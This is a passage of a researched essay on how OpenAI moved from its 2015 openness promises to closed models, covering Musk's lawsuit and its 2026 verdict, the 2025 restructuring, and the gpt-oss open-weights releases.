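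OpenAI eventually published GPT-2's weights and hoped this "test case" would help the developers of future powerful models, but seven months later it offered its own next model, GPT-3, through an API instead. In a later submission to a US government agency, OpenAI described GPT-3 as much more capable than any earlier language model, which is a reason for more caution. GPT-3 was also more valuable. In Tech Brew's *On OpenAI’s 5th birthday, we chatted with co-founder Greg Brockman*, Brockman called GPT-3 and its API OpenAI's first general-purpose system that was "immediately commercially valuable". He still attributed the change of policy to safety, and said the decisive moment was initially withholding GPT-2, because "there's no undo button for open source".

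TechTalks saw clear signs that OpenAI was becoming, at least in part, a product company. In September 2020, OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* reports that some observers linked secrecy to money, because laboratories closed their models at about the time the models became economically useful, and secrecy let their creators keep more of the value. OpenAI's timing fits this explanation well, but it also fits the safety explanation, since the same improvements made the models both more useful and easier to misuse.

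### GPT-4 and the competitive reason

With GPT-4, OpenAI stopped publishing much of what a paper on a model normally contains. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the model's scores on dozens of exams and explains how the developers predicted some of its performance from much smaller models. It leaves out the model's size, the hardware and computing power used, how the dataset was built and how the model was trained. OpenAI attributed these omissions to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

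Publishing these details, unlike publishing weights, would not have let anyone run OpenAI's model. It would have helped people with enough money build a similar one sooner, and in 2023 those people were mostly at other AI companies. Withholding the details therefore protected OpenAI's lead, but it made the public safer only if those companies would have been less careful than OpenAI, as in Scott Alexander's race between Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral.

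In *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe'* (Kahn, 2023), Sutskever said OpenAI had kept the details secret primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment". In *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*, he told James Vincent of The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected this to change.

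In April an interviewer at Stanford University asked him whether OpenAI had closed its models for safety or for money. According to the transcript in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), he replied that models were not yet capable enough for safety to be the reason. As an example of a model that nobody should release, he described one that could set up a biological research laboratory on its own, from renting the space to hiring the technicians. He also repeated the founders' argument that openness prevents power from concentrating among those who build AI.

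By Sutskever's account, OpenAI was withholding research mainly for a reason it had not mentioned in the Charter's clause on publishing. He told Kahn that OpenAI did not want commercial rivals to copy its achievement quickly. A careful laboratory may need a lead over its competitors to take its time on safety, but Sutskever didn't make that argument to Kahn or Vincent.

When Vincent asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing, Sutskever answered, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." If AGI is going to be extremely powerful, he said, open-sourcing it makes no sense. He had already accepted that argument in his January 2016 email, which was still private. He also predicted that within a few years it would be obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI was unwise. Less than two years later, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about openness, as Fortune's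 *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) reported.

### Musk, "ClosedAI" and the safety researchers

In January 2023 Microsoft announced a further $10 billion investment in OpenAI. In February, a month before GPT-4 appeared, Musk complained on Twitter that OpenAI had departed from what he intended in 2015. He wrote that he had named it for open source and meant it to be a nonprofit counterweight to Google. *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open* (Mollman, 2023) reproduces the tweet, in which he called OpenAI "a closed source, maximum-profit company effectively controlled by Microsoft".

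Musk was right that OpenAI's leading models were closed. He exaggerated in calling the company "maximum-profit", since the profit caps and the nonprofit's control were still in place. His claim that Microsoft "effectively controlled" OpenAI is debatable. Microsoft had no majority in 2019 and the nonprofit's board was formally in charge, but OpenAI relied on Microsoft for money and computers. Musk did not mention that he had answered "Yup" to Sutskever's proposal to become less open.

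Walid Magdy of the Alan Turing Institute in London said he didn't mind OpenAI sharing no technical details, as long as it renamed itself "ClosedAI". Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI competed with OpenAI in generating images, offered to match the salary of any OpenAI employee who wanted to work on open-source AI. OpenAI had earlier used its own openness to recruit from Google.

Ben Schmidt of the software company Nomic AI had a more practical objection, which would apply to any developer. He told Vincent that people need to know what a model learned from to judge where it will fail, and compared it to a self-driving car trained only in warm places, which nobody should trust in snow. William Falcon, head of Lightning AI, accepted that a company may keep secrets but worried that outside researchers could not suggest fixes for a model they knew nothing about. Sutskever granted that letting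 more people study models had merit, and said OpenAI gave some academic institutions access for this purpose. Access lets researchers find failures but doesn't show them what was in the training data. Vincent also suggested that OpenAI might have feared copyright claims. Sutskever said OpenAI withheld the data for the same reasons it withheld the model's size, but did not reply when Vincent asked whether the data included pirated material.

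Few works from these years cite Metz's Wired feature by name. TechCrunch, Kahn, Vincent and Mollman all quoted the December 2015 announcement instead. One exception is the reference article on OpenAI, which draws on the feature for its account of recruitment and cites it, among other sources, for OpenAI's early intention to make some patents and research public. The article then notes that the company later restricted its most capable models for competitive and safety reasons.

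Some people who worried about AI risk welcomed the change. In an online discussion after GPT-3's release, a former employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, wrote that the "Open" in OpenAI's name no longer fitted and that this seemed good for avoiding existential risk. He had friends at OpenAI, but his view follows from Alexander's and Bostrom's arguments whatever OpenAI's motives were. If publishing helps careless developers catch up, a laboratory that stops publishing to make money still slows them down.

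The same secrecy leaves more power with one company, which the founders had originally feared. Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Vincent that OpenAI had good reasons for withholding details of GPT-4 but that worries about centralised power were also valid. She thought independent third parties should have a greater role in deciding what was safe to release. OpenAI's GPT-4 report described a plan to show further technical details to outsiders who could advise the company on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of transparency, but OpenAI would still make the final decision.

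## Lawsuit, restructuring and partial reopening, 2024 to 2026

On 29 February 2024 Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in a California state court over the company's founding promises. Public statements of good intentions are rarely enforceable, so Musk needed something closer to a contract. His lawyers argued that he had given the laboratory money, time and help with recruiting on the condition that it stay a nonprofit "dedicated to creating safe, open-source AGI for public benefit" (complaint, quoted in Michigan Public 2024). They called this understanding the Founding Agreement and said it also obliged OpenAI to make its code open to the public (Fortune 2024).

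Nobody had signed a document called the "Founding Agreement". Musk's lawyers pieced it together from the founders' emails and the certificate of incorporation that OpenAI filed in Delaware in December 2015. The certificate is the strongest evidence for a duty to share technology, because it is a legal document that states the nonprofit's purpose. It says that the corporation "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", a broader promise than any in the founders' announcement that month. But "seek" and "when applicable" leave the decision with OpenAI, so the certificate would be hard to enforce against a board that said it had considered releasing a model and decided against it.

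Musk also claimed that GPT-4 was already AGI, which mattered because Microsoft's licence did not extend to AGI. Fortune (2024) reported that he demanded OpenAI continue its tradition of publishing all its research. OpenAI had no such tradition; it had encouraged its researchers to publish, but by 2019 it was withholding its best language model. OpenAI's lawyers called the allegations fictitious and the suit "frivolous" and "incoherent".

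Musk withdrew the suit in June 2024 and filed a new one in federal court on 5 August. The case became much narrower over the next twenty months. In January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled on whether it should go to trial. Her order, available on FindLaw, addressed four claims against OpenAI: breach of charitable trust, two kinds of fraud, and unjust enrichment. Musk dropped the fraud claims two days before the trial began, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*.

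A charitable trust arises when someone gives property for a particular charitable purpose and the recipient accepts it on those terms. The recipient must then use it for that purpose. Unjust enrichment means keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else, in this case the shares and pay that Altman and Brockman received as OpenAI moved away from its nonprofit structure.

Open research was still formally part of the case. In her January ruling, the judge wrote that Musk claimed to have attached "two fundamental terms" to his gifts: that OpenAI be open source and that it remain a nonprofit, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. By the trial, nearly everything he asked for concerned OpenAI's nonprofit status. He wanted about $134 billion in damages paid to OpenAI's charity, an order against the conversion to a for-profit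 company, and Altman's removal from the board. In 2024 he had asked a court to make OpenAI publish its research, but paying damages to the charity would have left GPT-4 and its successors as closed as before.

### Whether the gifts came with conditions

Estimates of Musk's donations to OpenAI range from $38 million to $45 million. In March 2025 the judge refused to block the restructuring while the case was pending, but she offered an early trial. Fortune (2025) explained that the case would depend on whether the donations had created a charitable trust. The judge called that question "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, and noted evidence that Musk himself had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company.

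This was OpenAI's main reply, and the emails support much of it. In 2017 the founders agreed that they needed far more money than donors would give. OpenAI's December 2024 post about Musk says that he demanded a majority of the shares, control of the company and the job of chief executive. In September 2017 he had a public benefit corporation registered for the purpose. Brockman and Sutskever refused, telling him that the arrangement could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Early in 2018 he proposed folding OpenAI into Tesla, and when the others turned that down too, he left the board.

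But on the day that Brockman and Sutskever refused, Musk told them to start something of their own or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". He wrote that he would give no more money until they firmly committed to stay, because otherwise he was a fool paying for their start-up. Altman answered that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. This exchange is the closest the emails come to an explicit condition followed by an assurance, but Musk had already given much of the money by then. Brockman's private notes from that November, which became public in January 2026, are also awkward for OpenAI. He did not want to say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they became a for-profit company three months later "then it was a lie". OpenAI said that Musk's side had quoted the notes out of context.

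The 2017 emails weaken Musk's claim that he cared about the nonprofit form for its own sake, but they don't show that the others were free to abandon it after taking his money. A donor who tried and failed to change the terms of a gift may still hold the recipient to the original terms.

The emails help Musk much less on open source. The founders quarrelled in 2017 about control and money, and hardly about publishing. Fortune described the founding idea as open-sourcing the technology so that no single company could control it, which fairly summarizes what Altman said in public. But Musk had answered "Yup" in January 2016 when Sutskever proposed sharing less as OpenAI got closer to building AI. Since Musk agreed to that, he can hardly have made permanent open-sourcing a condition of his later gifts.

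It is unclear whether either side introduced Metz's Wired feature as evidence. The closest known link is Brockman's March 2016 email to Musk about the magazine's fact-checker. The article would probably have added little in court, because the dispute was over what Altman and Brockman had promised Musk, not what they had told reporters.

In October 2025, OpenAI asked the judge to decide the case without a trial (OpenAI, 2025). She refused after a hearing on 7 January and wrote that the evidence was unclear. Her refusal meant only that she thought a reasonable jury could find for either side.

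### The verdict of May 2026

The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026. Musk testified that Altman and Brockman had looted a charity. According to The Decoder (2026), OpenAI's lawyers replied that his donations had no conditions attached and that OpenAI had restructured because it could not otherwise compete with Google DeepMind. Under cross-examination, Musk said that xAI, the rival company he founded in 2023, had "partly" used OpenAI's models to train its own. On the last day of testimony, the judge called the entire trial "a giant irony".

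On 18 May the nine jurors deliberated for about two hours and found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their finding was advisory, but the judge accepted it the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She then dismissed both claims.

Musk had three years to sue after learning of the alleged breach of trust. He filed the federal suit in August 2024, so he was too late if he knew before August 2021. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) reported that the jury found he had known of OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021. The capped-profit company was public knowledge by then, and when Microsoft licensed GPT-3 in September 2020, Musk wrote on Twitter that this seemed like the opposite of open and that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI.

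The first question on the verdict form was about timing, and the jurors never decided whether the founders' promises were binding or whether OpenAI broke them. Musk called the result a calendar technicality and insisted that everyone following the case knew Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity. The jury neither endorsed that view nor cleared OpenAI. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* rightly says that the core question remains unanswered, but it overstates the promise at issue. It says that OpenAI's charter committed the organisation to letting others use its models, code and research freely. OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains no such commitment, and the 2015 certificate has only the hedged clause about seeking to open source.

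Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but no ruling had been reported by early December 2026. He may struggle because appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge considered it a factual question when Musk had the relevant knowledge, and saw "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer. Even a successful appeal would probably only lead to another trial, this time on the promises.

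### From capped profits to ordinary shares

State attorneys general, like donors, can hold a charity to its purpose. For OpenAI, the relevant ones were in Delaware, where the nonprofit is registered, and California, where it operates. California's attorney general declined to join Musk's suit, but both were already examining OpenAI's plan to restructure.

OpenAI had published the plan in December 2024. The capped-profit company would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. Investors would hold ordinary shares with no limit on their returns. The nonprofit would own some of the shares and spend the proceeds on charity, but it would no longer control the company. OpenAI argued that investors wanted ordinary shares before they would provide as much money as it needed, and that the nonprofit would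 become one of the best funded in history.

In April 2025 a group of former OpenAI employees, legal scholars and AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, asked the two attorneys general to stop the restructuring. Their open letter, *Not for Private Gain*, took its title from the certificate's statement that OpenAI "is not organized for the private gain of any person". Their central argument was that the nonprofit existed to make sure AGI benefits humanity, and that it needed control of the company to do so. They said no sum of money could make up for losing that control, since a rich foundation that gives grants to hospitals and schools cannot stop the release of a dangerous system. They also considered OpenAI's need to compete irrelevant. In their view, the founders had knowingly accepted the disadvantages of a structure that restrained the pursuit of profit, and a charity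 cannot drop such restraints because they have become burdensome.

This argument is strong about the plan as it stood in December 2024, but weaker as a description of how the nonprofit had used its power. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he was back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. The nonprofit's formal control had proved weaker than the letter assumed, although one could also take that as a reason to strengthen it.

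Twelve former employees made a similar case in a brief supporting Musk's suit, which the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig filed for them. They said OpenAI had used the nonprofit's control as a selling point when recruiting staff. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a centre for nonprofit law at the University of California, Los Angeles, argued in more financial terms that control over a company that might build AGI is worth a great deal, and that a charity must get a fair price for giving it up.

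On 5 May 2025 OpenAI changed the plan. It said that after talks with civic leaders and the two attorneys general, the nonprofit would stay in control. The restructuring went ahead on that basis on 28 October. The nonprofit, now named the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. Microsoft received 27%, and employees and other investors 47%. The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The attorneys general also secured a commitment that directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, on questions of safety and security.

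The signatories therefore got much of what they wanted on control, at least formally. But almost the same people sit on both boards, so the foundation's independence depends on directors being willing to overrule decisions they made on the company's board. Outsiders also have little recourse if the company neglects its public purpose, because under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over that.

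The restructuring removed the profit cap. Under the old rules, the nonprofit would have received whatever was left once investors and staff had reached their limits. OpenAI never published the total of those limits. If it was $100 billion and OpenAI eventually paid out $120 billion, the nonprofit would have received $20 billion under the cap and would get about $31 billion with a 26% share. With a payout of $135 billion, the two arrangements are about equal. At $1 trillion, it would have received $900 billion under the cap but would get $260 billion with the share. The nonprofit also holds a warrant, which gives it a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. That would narrow the gap in the last case.

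The foundation gave up most of what it would have received if OpenAI became enormously successful, in exchange for a stake worth about $130 billion at the time, according to Fortune. That trade might make sense for a charity that doubted such success would come. But the company justified the cap on investors' returns in 2019 by saying that AGI would create far more value than OpenAI would owe investors, and it has not become less confident about AGI since.

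The foundation's share of OpenAI has shrunk as the company has raised more money, and stood at 22.5% in 2026, compared with Microsoft's 23.3%. OpenAI filed for a stock-market listing in June, a month after the verdict removed the largest legal obstacle. On 1 December, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that the listing had slipped to 2027 and that OpenAI was trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, less than it had sought in September. At that valuation, the foundation's holding would be worth about $280 billion.

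Altman told an interviewer it was "cool that public markets get to participate in value creation". In 2015 the founders had aimed to build "value for everyone rather than shareholders". A stock market listing lets many people become shareholders, but not everyone. The attorneys general's main conditions did not require OpenAI to publish research or release models.

### What OpenAI shares now

OpenAI began releasing language models again while lawyers argued about its structure. The table compares what OpenAI had shared by late 2026 with the December 2015 announcement.

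| Kind of openness | Promised in 2015 | Shared by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Researchers "strongly encouraged" to publish | Selected research, and safety reports on new models |
| Code | The same encouragement | Code for running the open-weights models, but not for training them |
| Patents | "(if any) will be shared with the world" | A pledge to use patents only defensively |
| Model weights | Nothing | The gpt-oss models and some specialised ones |
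| Training details | Nothing specific | Size and computing power for gpt-oss, and a record of pretraining loss |
| Access | AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible" | Free and paid use of closed models |

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The larger has about 117 billion parameters and runs on a single high-end graphics processor. The smaller has about 21 billion and runs on a good laptop. OpenAI said the larger model came close to o4-mini, a model it was then selling as a service, on its main reasoning tests. The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change or sell both models, and covers any OpenAI patents that running them would otherwise infringe.

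OpenAI withheld the training data and training code for gpt-oss. It did publish the models' size, the type of processor used and the training time, which was 2.1 million processor-hours for the larger model. It had kept such figures secret for GPT-4, but had less to lose by disclosing them for gpt-oss, which was not its best model. Two days after releasing gpt-oss, it launched GPT-5 and kept the weights private.

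Before the release, OpenAI tried to find out how much harm someone could do with the weights. Its researchers retrained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as an attacker might, and reported the results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). The retrained versions stayed below the level that OpenAI classes as high risk, and added little to what people could already do with other developers' open-weights models. This was better evidence than OpenAI had for GPT-2, but it depends on OpenAI's researchers being at least as good at retraining the model as a real attacker, and a later technique could make the same weights more dangerous.

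In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weights models that check text against a written content policy, such as a website's own rules. The release fits well with Bostrom's view that safety techniques were the safest technical work to share.

All of these releases go beyond what the founders promised in the 2015 announcement, which did not mention weights. They fall well short of what Altman told Levy that month, that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. OpenAI still sells its leading models, including GPT-6, only as a service, and the models it gives away are useful but too weak to threaten that business. Releasing these weaker models does little to create the balance among many AIs that Musk and Altman had wanted.

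The founders worded their patent promise firmly, and OpenAI has clearly done less than it promised. It holds patents but has pledged not to assert them against anyone who does not threaten it with a claim or harm the company or its users. This protects most people most of the time, but OpenAI decides what counts as harm, and a pledge not to sue is weaker than the royalty-free sharing that Levy described.

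On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published a record of its base models' pretraining loss in a post titled "Perplexity and Intelligence". Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. That month, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used the figures in "Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss" to calculate that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

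These numbers show how fast OpenAI's models improved but not how OpenAI improved them, so a rival cannot build anything from them. They help people judge how much time society has to prepare, though they might also make competitors hurry, as Bostrom had warned. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the measurement or compare other companies' models on the same text.
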